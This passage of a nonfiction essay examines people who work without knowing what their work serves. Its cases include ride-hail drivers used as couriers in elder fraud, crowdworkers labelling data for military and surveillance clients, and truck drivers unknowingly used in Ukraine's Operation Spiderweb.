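The pandemic also began a few months into the change, and in 2021 Uber was short of drivers just as passengers were returning. It would have helped to separate these causes if Uber's announcement had included a comparison with a neighbouring state where drivers still could not see destinations, but it did not. Uber did say it had tested the five-in-ten rule and found that it improved pick-up times. A test is better evidence than a comparison with the year before, but Uber gave no figures.

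It seems very likely that drivers refused more trips because they could see the destination and refuse without penalty. The evidence that poor districts suffered is much weaker, because none of Uber's figures shows where the refused trips would have gone. The figures also give no sign that anyone objected to what a trip was for. Drivers who turn down four requests out of five are probably looking for better pay.

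In September 2022 Uber began showing destinations again in some California cities. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2022) told drivers they would see the fare and the pickup and dropoff locations "no matter what your acceptance rate is". This time Uber had also stopped basing fares only on fixed rates for time and distance. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* says the new system generally pays less for long trips and more for short ones. Paying more for unpopular trips is a fairer way to get drivers to make them than hiding the destination, although drivers who dislike the people in a district can still refuse to go there.

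Drivers can now see the fare but can no longer see how Uber calculates it. Laws on algorithmic transparency have begun to address this problem. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch objected that the secrecy "makes it impossible to verify", as The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported.

### Knowing the address but not the contents

When a ride app hides the destination, the driver knows she is carrying a passenger but not where. A delivery app may show her both addresses, the fare and the route, but not what is in a sealed parcel or why somebody wants it moved. Similarly, truck drivers in a covert operation knew their routes but not that they were carrying hidden drones.

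Platforms do tell drivers about some contents. DoorDash, for example, marks orders that include alcohol. A restaurant also has its own record of each meal order, but a parcel may come from a stranger's house, and the driver can then rely only on what the stranger says is inside.

Uber's parcel service, Uber Connect, bans alcohol, medicines and illegal drugs. It also requires senders to seal their parcels securely, according to RideGuru's *Are Uber drivers being used as “Drug Mules”?* (2022), so drivers can't easily check for banned items. Six drivers in the US and Australia told NBC News about packages that had looked suspicious. Police in Chicago and the Tampa area said they had seen such drug cases, but police in Washington and Houston said it wasn't a problem there, so it is unclear how common these cases are.

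Even a driver who is fairly sure may be afraid to act. In Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used*, a Miami driver pointed out that the sender can see the driver's first name, car and number plate, and said, "You have to choose your safety." A crowdworker who walked away from the payment card had much less to fear, because the requester didn't know what she looked like or what she drove.

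### The killing of Lo-Letha Hall

On the morning of 25 March 2024, scammers repeatedly called William Brock, an 81-year-old man in South Charleston, Ohio. They threatened him and demanded $12,000, supposedly as bond money for a relative. One of them then used the Uber app to send a driver to collect a package from his house.

The driver was Lo-Letha Hall, 61. According to The Root's *White Ohio Man Who Killed Black Uber Driver*, Brock held her at gunpoint, took her phone and demanded to know who the callers were. She tried to explain who she was and get back into her car. He shot her six times, and she died during surgery.

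Investigators concluded that the same scammer had deceived both Brock and Hall and that Hall knew nothing about the calls (WOSU, 2026). Brock said he had believed the people trying to steal from him had sent her. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping, and on 2 February a judge sentenced him to 21 years to life (Dayton Daily News, *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver*, 2026). After the verdict, the prosecutor said nobody had yet brought the scammers to justice.

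Hall knew which house she was going to and that she was there for a package, so a fuller offer screen would not have saved her. She needed to know that the man inside had spent the morning on the phone with people who were threatening him. Uber could not have told her that either, unless it already suspected the account that ordered the trip. As at Oak Ridge, the people who hid the purpose of the work also kept the worker from seeing that she was in danger.

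Brock was right that the people on the phone had sent Hall, since they had ordered the car, but she was not working with them as he thought. When he demanded information about them, she could only tell him about an Uber booking. An accomplice could have told the same story, which is one reason unwitting couriers have trouble convincing people they are innocent.

### How fraudsters use drivers as couriers

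*Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2026) describes a Massachusetts case in which a gang used this method on a larger scale. Callers in the Dominican Republic telephoned elderly Americans. An "opener" pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident, then a "closer" called as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for legal fees in cash. A "runner" in the United States ordered a car to the victim's house. The victim handed the driver a package, and the driver took it to the runner, who was waiting nearby.

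By paying a fare, the runner avoided going to the victim's doorstep, where a neighbour or a camera might have seen him. Sometimes the gang also ordered a car to drive the victim to the bank for more money. Investigators found over 400 victims, whose average age was 84. They lost more than $5 million in total, or roughly $12,500 each. Four men had pleaded guilty by July 2026.

Each driver saw one old person and one package, so only someone who could compare trips could see the pattern. St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported that court documents link one alleged runner to rideshare accounts that collected at least $350,000. WAMC's *Mass. DOJ officials announce break up of international call center scam* (2025) reports that, according to authorities, Uber eventually flagged such rides. Uber had all the orders in its own files, as the British trade department did in 1988, but Uber noticed the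 pattern.

The FBI counted at least 1,737 collections of cash or gold by couriers of every kind in the US between 2023 and 2025, with losses of more than $186.2 million, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *FBI alert sounds alarm on costly elder fraud scams* (2025). That is about $107,000 per collection, far more than the average victim lost in the Massachusetts case. Fraudsters who expect that much have a good reason to send someone they know, so app drivers may have carried only a small part of the total.

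In Britain, victims reported 1,891 courier frauds in 2025, up from 1,721 the year before, and lost more than £21 million, according to the City of London Police's *Over 70s targeted as courier fraud exceeds £21 million in 2025*. The force says criminals are using courier services more to collect the goods. Neither country's total separates unwitting drivers from paid accomplices.

Some drivers in these cases have faced little trouble. In 2021 an Uber driver in Florida delivered $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's money to the person who had hired him. WINK News' *Updated grandparents scam involves Uber drivers* (2021) reported that he cooperated with detectives, who did not charge him. Police in Parma, Ohio, have stopped drivers at the victim's house after relatives raised the alarm, asked what the scammer had told them, and followed them to the drop-off to make arrests. These arrests depend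 on a relative noticing in time and a driver being willing to help.

*Uber & Bolt drivers warned*, an article on the British drivers' site DM News, describes two drivers who were each booked to carry an envelope. In Milton Keynes, a driver for Uber's rival Bolt collected a letter from an elderly woman, became suspicious and opened it. He found bank cards with their PINs attached, cancelled the booking and went to the police. An Uber driver from Liverpool took a similar envelope to London without opening it, and the people who received it reportedly spent £2,800. Police arrested him, and he lost his taxi licence while they investigated. The site is the only source for both stories. It advises drivers to ask the sender to open the envelope in front of them, but plenty of honest customers would refuse to show a driver their post.

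Fraudsters also try to keep drivers from becoming suspicious. The Cape Coral Police Department's *Fraud Alert* (2023) says that callers told victims in Florida to package the money so that the driver wouldn't recognize it.

In TaxiPoint's *COURIER FRAUD*, a member of the City of London Police's fraud-reporting service lists warning signs, including an anxious elderly passenger who stays on the phone taking instructions, a request to wait outside a bank or jeweller, and a passenger who wants to go from the station to a house and straight back. The article suggests asking whether anyone has told the passenger what to say or has arranged to collect money from them later, and ringing 999 if a fraud seems to be under way. Nearly all of this assumes a passenger in the car, but a driver who has come for a parcel may see the victim for only a few seconds at the door.

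Some newer frauds are easier for drivers to spot. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes a scheme in which the courier has to prove who sent him by giving a password or showing a dollar bill with a particular serial number. A driver who gets that instruction for an ordinary parcel has reason to be suspicious before leaving the car.

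## Data labelling for armies and surveillance, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the American satellite company DigitalGlobe invited US citizens to earn money by searching its pictures from home. In a post preserved in *Curious about the buzz over crowdsourcing*, from Maxar, the group DigitalGlobe later joined, a manager called the new service, GeoHIVE, "Uber for imagery analysis" and wrote that the results would help the US government and its allies protect national security. Yet a woman who found GeoHIVE's tasks on Mechanical Turk did them for a long time without learning that they served this purpose.

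### One label, from a key press to a public dataset

One kind of GeoHIVE label can be traced nearly all the way to its users because the researchers who ordered it published their method. In *Functional Map of the World*, Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) describe how they collected more than a million satellite images to teach software what buildings and land are for. Most of them worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They searched sources such as a NATO dictionary of map features and chose 62 categories of place, including zoos, hospitals, prisons, border checkpoints and military facilities.

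If an online map showed a prison at a certain spot, for example, a GeoHIVE worker would look at a satellite picture and press 1 if the prison was there, 2 if it wasn't and 3 if clouds hid it. If the picture passed, someone from a trusted group drew a box round the prison, and other trusted workers graded the box. The labels took 642 people about 2,800 hours, an average of a little over four hours each. GeoHIVE also recruited through its own website, so it is unclear how many of the 642 came from Mechanical Turk.

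The worker knew that she was looking for prisons, but may not have known who wanted software that could find them. DigitalGlobe knew more, since one of its employees was a co-author. The laboratory knew that its money came from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, and its researchers hoped that the dataset would also help with disaster relief. The researchers then put the images, labels and trained software online for anyone to use. After that, nobody in the chain could have told the worker what her labels would be used for, because that depended on whoever downloaded them.

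The labels suited some uses better than others. The laboratory's best software scored 0.73 for prisons, 0.66 for military facilities and 0.33 for police stations, on a scale where 1 means no missed places and no false alarms.

Maxar's *The power of a human network*, a post from 2018, describes another GeoHIVE job, in which workers labelled more than a million objects in 60 classes for an unnamed customer. Maxar called the classes relevant to humanitarian aid and disaster response. Two US defence bodies put together xView, a dataset that also has 60 classes. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), they wanted xView to encourage new tools for national security as well as disaster response. If this was the same job, Maxar left out the national security purpose.

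### Tyre tracks in a desert

In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when she was recovering from health problems and needed to work from home. In late 2016 she qualified for GeoHIVE's tasks, which she looked forward to because she had studied geology and enjoyed learning mapping software. She marked whales, nesting cranes and Galápagos tortoises, and felt she was doing something good.

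Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on the site, one of her tasks was to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a sandy place with low, sparse shrubs. The page did not include the region's name or a reason for the task. A set of 10 to 15 pictures typically paid 25 to 65 cents, or roughly 2 to 6 cents a picture.

She did only a few before stopping. She tried to tell herself that somebody wanted to bring people food and water or find out where roads were needed, but she kept feeling that the aim was to catch them. She gave up all her GeoHIVE work.

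The instruction and the examples together revealed the purpose of the job. Functional Map of the World also had a category for border checkpoints, but any mapmaker would want to include those. Footpaths and lone tyre tracks across a border matter mainly to someone interested in people who avoid the checkpoints. If GeoHIVE had asked her to mark every path in the picture, it could have collected much the same labels while revealing far less about their purpose.

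Like the labeller with 500 photographs of one square, she saw many pictures of the same kind of place together. She also knew what GeoHIVE had asked for before, unlike a newcomer.

Kauffman stopped before she knew anything for certain, and investigated afterwards. She and other workers could investigate because GeoHIVE posted its tasks under its own name. They found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor, which had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. In 2022 Maxar signed another contract, worth $202 million, to serve nine government agencies.

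These contracts show who the company worked for, but not who ordered the border task. Maxar's 2018 post describes a job that sounds very similar. A customer wanted to find smuggling and human trafficking, so GeoHIVE asked workers to tag every road and tyre track that crossed from Algeria into Tunisia, Libya or Mali. In under three hours they found 2,315 tyre tracks and five paved roads. No published evidence connects this job with Kauffman's, and she did not know which desert she was looking at. Even if it was the same job, she might still have objected, because tyre tracks could lead police to migrants as well as traffickers, and someone can want to help catch traffickers without wanting to help arrest migrants.

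Kauffman accepts that she may have contributed to a good project. Maxar's *The rise of the HIVE* lists the Canadian Wildlife Service and Parks Canada as customers alongside the US Department of Defense, so the wildlife tasks were probably genuine. After Hurricane Michael hit Florida in 2018, GeoHIVE workers checked 7,167 buildings for damage in almost three hours. But the pleasant tasks worked partly like a cover story, because while counting tortoises she saw no reason to look into the company.

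Her account is a recollection from years later, and she now campaigns for data workers, including for a way to opt out of military and surveillance tasks. She doesn't mention any penalty for stopping. She needed the money and had no other job, but she could drop one requester and keep working for the others.

### Google as an anonymous customer

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, aimed to use AI to sort through thousands of hours of drone video and help analysts choose targets. The Intercept reported in 2019, using emails it had obtained, that Google sent raw images and instructions for the project in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a microtask company later renamed Figure Eight. The crowdworkers who labelled the images were not told who the client was.

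CrowdFlower's workers marked buildings, trees and other objects in pictures taken from above to train Google's software to tell them apart. Results began to arrive over the following month as engineers improved the instructions. The military wanted analysts to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles connected with it.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know that Google or the military was involved. He said that customers could choose to identify themselves, but "Most of the time, it's kept anonymous." One former worker said that people usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would get the data, so they did not know the end use. Another said that Figure Eight named the client only in a few situations, typically academic studies.

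Figure Eight offered similar labelling to makers of driverless cars, so marking trees and buildings was routine. The aerial pictures might have made some workers curious, but many civilian customers use them too.

Google's employees knew who they worked for, and when they learned about Maven, some resigned and others protested until executives agreed not to renew the contract. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he had heard of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. This is very weak evidence that they didn't mind, because their part in the project had attracted little attention, and a worker who did hear about it could not have told whether her labels of trees and buildings had gone to the Pentagon.

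With several firms in the chain, outsiders also found it harder to get answers. When The Intercept asked whether crowdworkers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

### A visible name on Toloka

Workers on Toloka, a microtask platform then owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian technology company Yandex, could often see which company had ordered a task. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), two of these companies were NTechLab and Tevian, which supplied software to Moscow's public surveillance system. The system scans faces and compares them with a watchlist.

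The tasks looked harmless, if sometimes creepy. Some workers drew boxes round human bodies, including in a security-camera picture of a girls' dance class. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024) describes a task in which workers watched a clip of a man passing a street camera in Moscow and had to say whether he "runs", "rides a bike" or performs "another action". Other tasks paid people for photographs of their own faces. One offered 50 cents for five photographs from people of African, Latin American or Asian heritage, whose faces facial recognition software often recognises less reliably.

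Reporters found that people in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done tasks for the two companies. A worker in Bangladesh could see the name NTechLab on the screen, but she would have had to look it up to learn what the company did, and seeing a man on a bicycle gave her no reason to. Kauffman also had a name to go on, but the tyre tracks gave her a further clue. One worker in India, whom the reporters call Santosh, was worried when he learned what the company did. "Nobody knows how they are training the data," he said.

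Police in Russia used face recognition against protesters. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* gives figures from the Russian human-rights group OVD-Info, which linked the technology to the detention of 454 people who had protested in 2021 against the jailing of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. After Navalny died in prison in February 2024, Moscow's cameras helped police find at least 19 people who had commemorated him, including a woman who laid flowers.

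Police also stopped Julia Scherbakova, a former local politician, while she was taking her daughter to nursery. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024), they accused her of attending a protest for Navalny, but she says they had the wrong person.

Zittrain had imagined crowdworkers comparing protesters' faces one by one. Toloka's workers helped to improve programs that can search for anyone, but did not identify people themselves. The same few cents' worth of work could therefore contribute to many arrests or to none. NTechLab and Tevian also have other customers, and nobody has traced a particular worker's boxes to the software on Moscow's cameras.

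The workers had already published most of the evidence without realising it, in tips on Facebook and Reddit and in YouTube videos they made to help each other finish tasks faster. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that reporters collected these posts and noticed the two companies' names. They also recorded the date of each post. The European Union had imposed sanctions on both companies in July 2023 over human-rights violations, but two people posted recordings of the same NTechLab task that September. One recording briefly showed news headlines from 4 September on the phone.

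Toloka replied that the two companies had a contract only with its Russian subsidiary, and that they had posted very little work while Yandex was moving its Russian clients to a separate platform. It said that its Swiss, EU and US companies had never served the two companies or received money from them, and that it does not cooperate with clients who use Toloka for unethical purposes. Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab. NTechLab had told Reuters in 2023 that the Moscow metro no longer used its software and that customers manage the software themselves, but it would not comment on the city's other cameras.

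### A true answer that left something out

In *'I hope this isn't for weapons'*, Miceli (2024) recalls meeting Fatma, a young Syrian woman, in Sofia in June 2019. Fatma had fled Aleppo with her family at 17 and was living in a refugee camp, where a labelling company had recruited her. This was probably the same company that labelled the damaged cars, and Miceli was doing fieldwork at that company that summer.

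Fatma was separating trees from bushes in satellite pictures, and cars from people, roads and buildings. Miceli asked whether the pictures could be of Syria. Fatma thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar. "I hope this isn't for weapons," she whispered.

Her manager told Miceli that the company had a strong policy of rejecting work for warfare, and that the client was a central European firm developing automatic piloting for air transport. The client's website confirmed this but also described the technology as suitable for drones, including for surveillance. The manager may have believed her answer was complete. A client can satisfy a labelling company's rule against warfare with one product and sell the same technology for another purpose, so the labelling company would have to keep checking. Miceli could not establish whether the pictures showed Syria or whether anyone used the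 labels for weapons.

Staff at the Sofia company underestimated how much the annotators might wonder about their work. Miceli and colleagues quote the founder as saying many people found it too difficult to imagine what the data was for. An intern said she had never heard any of the refugees ask, and thought a lack of curiosity might be one reason. Fatma was curious, but she whispered her worry to a visiting researcher. She is only one worker, but managers can't reliably judge how curious workers are by whether they ask questions.

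The managers did not always have answers themselves. In the face classification project, the founder knew the client was developing face recognition for mobile phones. She did not know where the pictures had come from, or whether the people in them had been told how a company would use their images. Managers elsewhere told Miceli and colleagues that labelling firms sometimes pass parts of a large project to other firms, whose managers may know even less.

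### Two minutes of Somali

Workers can tell even less from voice recordings than from satellite pictures about why somebody wants them labelled. Miceli reports that Germany's migration office analyses asylum seekers' dialects to help establish where they come from, and that workers on the platform Clickworker supplied voice samples for developing the system. Developers could have used the same samples to build speech recognition for phones.

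Appen, an Australian company, built a large catalogue of recordings and text in many languages and sold it to firms that make speech and translation software. It also sold to armed forces. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), by reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that Appen won $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020.

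Of this, $145,000 was for work connected with Rivet Joint, a US Air Force surveillance aircraft that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. Appen supplied language data for a project called "tactical language interpreter". The reporters found only one other reference to it, in a veterans' newsletter, which described an AI system for processing voice data. They could not find out whether the Air Force used Appen's data to analyse intercepted conversations, test new equipment or train the crew. When they asked several military units for documents, one sent 720 pages with everything blacked out.

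Two other contracts specifically mentioned Somali. One was for a database of telephone conversations with transcriptions, for building speech-recognition systems. The other was an Air Force research project on using speech and audio for military purposes. The reporters found no evidence that either was connected to Rivet Joint.

Appen found it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia because of international sanctions, so it looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. Ismail, whose name the reporters changed, had left Somalia as a child. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed recordings, working from Kakuma, a remote refugee camp in the Kenyan desert. He thought the pay was good at the time. Many of his friends did the same work, and they used to ask each other, "what is it about?"

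The transcribers could not work out what the recordings were for. Each recording lasted about two minutes, and they came in no order. One might feature someone talking in a market, and the next someone complaining about security in the city. Appen hid even the project manager's name. The instructions were to type exactly what the speakers said, including interruptions and background noise, which a phone company, an aid agency and an army would all have wanted.

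Kauffman's instructions had told her what to look for, which suggested why somebody might want it. A transcriber has to write down everything, so they cannot tell from the instructions which words matter to the client. Ismail and his friends could compare what they had heard, as the labellers with photographs of the square could have done if they had been free to talk. But a few more fragments about markets and meetings did not help them work out the purpose, because the client probably did not want the recordings for their topic. A client training speech recognition may need a wide range of voices and care very little what they talk about.

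Nobody has established that Ismail's transcriptions went to the US military. The language fits, and he worked for Appen during the period of the military contracts. But he remembers news reports and public meetings, which don't sound much like the telephone conversations in one of the Somali contracts. The research project is a closer match, but its published description is too vague to confirm it. Appen may have sold his work to a technology company, the military or both.

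The question matters more to him than to most workers, because US forces have been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007. Airwars, a group that monitors conflicts, estimates that US forces have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

Many people inside Appen knew little more. All nine former managers who spoke to the reporters said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One of them, whom the reporters call Will, managed teams of Somali workers and understood their projects' technical aims, but didn't always know why a client needed the data. He knew some of his projects were for military agencies and generally thought of them as helpful and peaceful. Once, though, he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

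Appen did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which owns three Rivet Joint aircraft, declined to comment on the contracts.

### Reasons for keeping military customers secret

Armed forces have a better reason for secrecy than a company that wants to protect a product plan. If a task page had named Rivet Joint and asked for a particular dialect, readers could have guessed where the aircraft was going to listen. Workers also pass on such details without meaning any harm. Reporters used screenshots and tutorial videos to learn what two Russian companies were training, and a foreign intelligence service could learn about the Pentagon's work in the same way. Figure Eight had many users in Russia. Kauffman herself writes that she understands the need to keep classified work secret.

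The work can also be worth doing. Software that processes Somali badly could lead an analyst to suspect the wrong person, so a careful transcription might protect somebody. The same transcription might also help the military find more people to attack, and a transcriber who knew about the contract would have to weigh that harm against the protection. Many people would gladly do paid work for their own country's forces, and GeoHIVE's first announcement was aimed at them.

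That announcement also suggests that customers can disclose more than they usually do. DigitalGlobe publicly named national security as GeoHIVE's purpose without revealing any locations. A similar line on the task page would have told Kauffman enough to decide whether to do the work, since she says she would not knowingly have worked for the military or the Department of Homeland Security.

A label like that could itself have endangered Ismail. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that US forces are fighting in Somalia, might treat someone who knowingly worked for US forces as an enemy, so a refugee with family in Somalia could be safer not knowing. But without the label, he might still be in danger if the connection came out, and he would not have had the chance to decide whether the pay was worth the risk.

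Appen could have told workers that its customers included armed forces, even when it could not name the customer for a particular dataset. It sold some datasets from a catalogue and might not have known who would buy them.

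## People used unknowingly in covert operations, 2017 to 2026

Appen sold language data to armed forces, but nobody has shown that it set up Ismail's job as a cover. In some other cases, the planners of a covert operation hired people for parts of it under an ordinary pretext. They could often see far more than a transcriber could. They met their employer, handled the goods and knew where they were going, but the pretext fitted everything they saw.

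### Counting cash machines for an unnamed client

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, ran an app that paid people small sums to answer surveys, note food prices or photograph streets and shops. Many of its users lived in poorer countries. In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that some of their work had served the US military, and that the company had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017.

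In 2019 Premise offered to help American special forces in Afghanistan by mapping places such as mosques, banks and internet cafés and recording mobile-phone and Wi-Fi signals. The newspaper also described a company document in which counting bus stops or cash machines was a way to get users moving around while their phones gathered data in the background.

The client for such a task didn't need the count at all, though a user might sensibly guess that a bank wanted to know where its rivals had machines. The labeller with her street photographs, by contrast, could be sure that somebody wanted the boxes. These documents show what Premise offered its clients, but they are weaker evidence of what its users did.

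One user in Kabul told the newspaper that he had seen tasks asking for photographs of Shiite mosques in a district that Islamic State had attacked several times. He thought the tasks might be spying, so he didn't do them. He didn't know who the client was and may have been mistaken, but he lost very little by turning the work down.

Maury Blackman, then the company's chief executive, replied that this was not intelligence work, because anyone with a phone could collect the same information. He said the company was proud if governments used its data to protect their citizens and allies. A photograph of a mosque's front door reveals no secret, but that would not have helped a user in Kabul if an armed group had caught him taking one for a foreign army.

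In February 2022 Ukraine's military accused Premise of using its app to collect targets for Russia. Blackman called this false, and the company suspended its work in Ukraine. The military does not appear to have published evidence for the claim. Premise's users there could not have confirmed or refuted it, since they didn't know who had ordered their tasks.

### A prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in a departure hall at Kuala Lumpur's airport and smeared a liquid containing the nerve agent VX on his face. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said they had thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show.

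According to their lawyers, men posing as television producers had hired the women separately over the previous weeks and paid them to play pranks on strangers in public places, using harmless liquids. By the time they reached the airport, the women had done this several times without hurting anyone. The rehearsals taught them what to do and gave them good reason to believe they were working on a television show.

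The women might have noticed that the liquid was different this time. Malaysian police said the women must have known it was poisonous, because security cameras showed them hurrying to the toilets to wash their hands. Their lawyers replied that anyone would wash off an oily liquid after a prank. Police arrested Huong at the same airport two days after the attack, and she probably would not have returned there if she had known the liquid was poisonous. The North Korean men whom prosecutors accused of directing the attack had flown out within hours.

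Prosecutors charged both women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. In August 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a planned conspiracy to order them to present a defence. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. The judge discharged her but did not acquit her. Huong's request for the same treatment failed. She pleaded guilty in April to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means and went home in May, after more than two years in custody.

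No court therefore decided whether either woman had known. If they were telling the truth, they were what criminal law calls innocent agents, people used to commit a crime who lack the guilty knowledge it requires. Their different outcomes are poor evidence that one knew more than the other, since their accounts were much the same and one woman's government had lobbied earlier and harder.

### Five truck drivers from Chelyabinsk

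On 1 June 2025, drones took off from trucks parked near four Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft there. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had hidden the drones in wooden cabins. The SBU called the plan Operation Spiderweb and says the drones hit 41 aircraft. Kohanets, in *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU's Operation Spiderweb*, writes that satellite pictures confirmed that at least 13 were destroyed or badly damaged.

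Artem Tymofeyev, who was born in Ukraine and lived in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, ran a logistics firm there as a front with his wife, Kateryna. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) says that the firm's drivers carried various cargoes, which made the business more convincing. Kohanets, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation from December 2025, adds that the SSU screened the drivers for men who were reliable but not inquisitive.

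Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) draws on interviews with two of the drivers' families and a former colleague. Mikhail Ryumin, 55, and Vasily Pytikov, 62, heard about the work from someone at a truck stop. They spent about two months repairing the firm's used trucks for 50,000 roubles (about $600) a month. Then each set off on his first run with a prefabricated cabin.

Ryumin's wife, Galina, saw the cabin and remembered that the travel documents were in order. Viktor, the former colleague, had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years, and they had always been sealed. He said he would have taken this load too, and asked, "You're not going to start taking the walls apart, are you?"

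*Russian Truck Drivers Reveal How They Unwittingly Became Pawns in Operation Spiderweb* (Kulakova, 2025) reports that one driver told investigators a businessman had contracted Artem. The Insider's *Owner of four trucks used to launch drones in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb* reports that, according to the drivers, an unknown person phoned on the day of the attack and told them where to stop.

Most of what now looks suspicious, including the worn-out trucks and a late call about where to park, was probably routine for a long-haul driver. Some of the men knew each other. Pytikov and Ryumin could have told each other where they were going, but they would only have learned that one cabin was going to the Far East and another to a region near Moscow. They would have had to put all five destinations on a map of air bases to see the pattern.

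The drivers' ignorance also caused trouble for the people deceiving them, because men who thought they were delivering huts had no reason to give up a holiday. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, complained that drivers disappeared for a week around May Day and again for Victory Day on 9 May. By his account, which UNITED24 Media published, this delayed the operation by about a month.

### The driver who telephoned his employer

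One driver did see the drones. About 300 kilometres into a 3,200-kilometre journey, he noticed that the roof of his cabin had shifted, according to the Wall Street Journal's account as Kohanets relays it. He phoned Tymofeyev in shock. Charter97 (2025), citing the newspaper, quotes him as shouting, "There are drones under the roof."

Tymofeyev pretended to know nothing about them. Maliuk then told him to say that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for monitoring wildlife. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* points out that the explosives were not visible from outside. The driver accepted the story and repaired the roof with help from a local tractor driver. According to RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025), he sent a photograph of the roof back in place and drove on.

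All these reports go back to the Wall Street Journal, which relied on people who had taken part in the operation and had reason to tell the story well. Maliuk's account in UNITED24 Media differs slightly. He said that one of his associates accidentally opened the roof in front of a driver, and that the SBU backed up the wildlife story with a bonus payment. He gave the driver's age as 63, a year older than the oldest of the five in Mediazona's report, so it is uncertain who the driver was and how he came to see the drones. In both versions, he saw them and then believed what his employer told him.

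The driver had done much of what American export guidance asks of a supplier who spots a red flag. He asked about something odd and got an answer that explained what he could see. But he was asking his boss, who was lying to him with help from the head of the SBU. His question also warned the SBU that its secret was out, and gave it a chance to have the roof closed before anybody else looked inside. The operation would have been at greater risk if he had rung a friend instead.

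It is harder to say whether he should have gone to the police. Ukraine had been attacking Russia with drones for years by then, so a hidden load of them was a much stronger warning than a worn-out truck. But wildlife surveys do use drones, and he would have had to accuse the man who paid him based on a guess. If the SBU did pay him a bonus, the money gave him another reason to stop thinking about it. He may have fully believed the explanation or just been relieved to have one.

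Other drivers also rang Tymofeyev for help. When Ryumin's truck broke down, he asked Tymofeyev for money to repair it. According to Ryumin's wife, Tymofeyev said he was in China and would sort it out when he got back. Forces News reports that Tymofeyev and his wife left Russia for Kazakhstan four days before the attack.

Another driver complained of an electrical problem inside one of the cabins and then stopped answering his phone. The SBU later learned that a fire and explosion had killed him. He was almost certainly Pytikov, the only driver who died. Pytikov's truck caught fire on a highway in the Amur region on the day of the attack. A video shows a man entering the trailer with something red in his hand just before an explosion. Viktor recognised the man as his friend and wondered whether the red object was a fire extinguisher.

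If Pytikov thought he was putting out a fire in an empty wooden hut, going in was a reasonable risk. Tymofeyev could have told him to keep away, but he would have had to give the real reason or invent one, and he may not have had time.

### Fifteen months in custody

Ryumin was dozing in his cab when a jolt woke him. He thought a rat had caused the noise, then looked up and saw the drones. He phoned his wife, who told him to call the police. In the Irkutsk region, truckers at a rest stop threw stones at the drones coming out of Andrey Merkuryev's trailer. The four surviving drivers say they called the authorities themselves, according to Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026).

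Russian authorities arrested all four and charged them with terrorism. Ryumin's state-appointed lawyer told the family that he could get anything from ten years to life. An investigator had told Galina that they would release him in two months.

The drivers' defence was that they had been deceived, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had told journalists the same. His statement was of limited use in a Russian court, because Ukraine would have had good reason to deny that the drivers were agents even if they were. The drivers' behaviour is better evidence that they were deceived. The Insider's *Russian truck drivers who unknowingly transported Ukrainian drones during Operation Spiderweb* (2026) notes that videos show them trying to knock the drones down, and that none of them tried to evade investigators. The Tymofeyevs, who knew about the operation, had left the country.

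The investigators nevertheless claimed that the drivers belonged to an organised group. Meduza reports that some worked for Tymofeyev's business, while investigators allege that he approached the others as an ordinary customer. That allegation is at least as consistent with the drivers' account, that they thought he was an ordinary customer, as it is with the charge.

In September 2026 Anatoly Razinkin, a senior official in the Prosecutor General's Office, refused to approve the indictment. He said that the investigators had found no direct evidence of guilt and that the circumstantial evidence was too weak to take to court. On 16 September the Moscow City Court refused to extend the drivers' detention and released them, more than fifteen months after the attack.

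Seregina's *Мосгорсуд освободил водителей фур* (2026) reported that the Moscow City Court had replaced the truck drivers' detention with a ban on certain activities, and that prosecutors had sent the case back for further investigation. The men still faced charges, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026).

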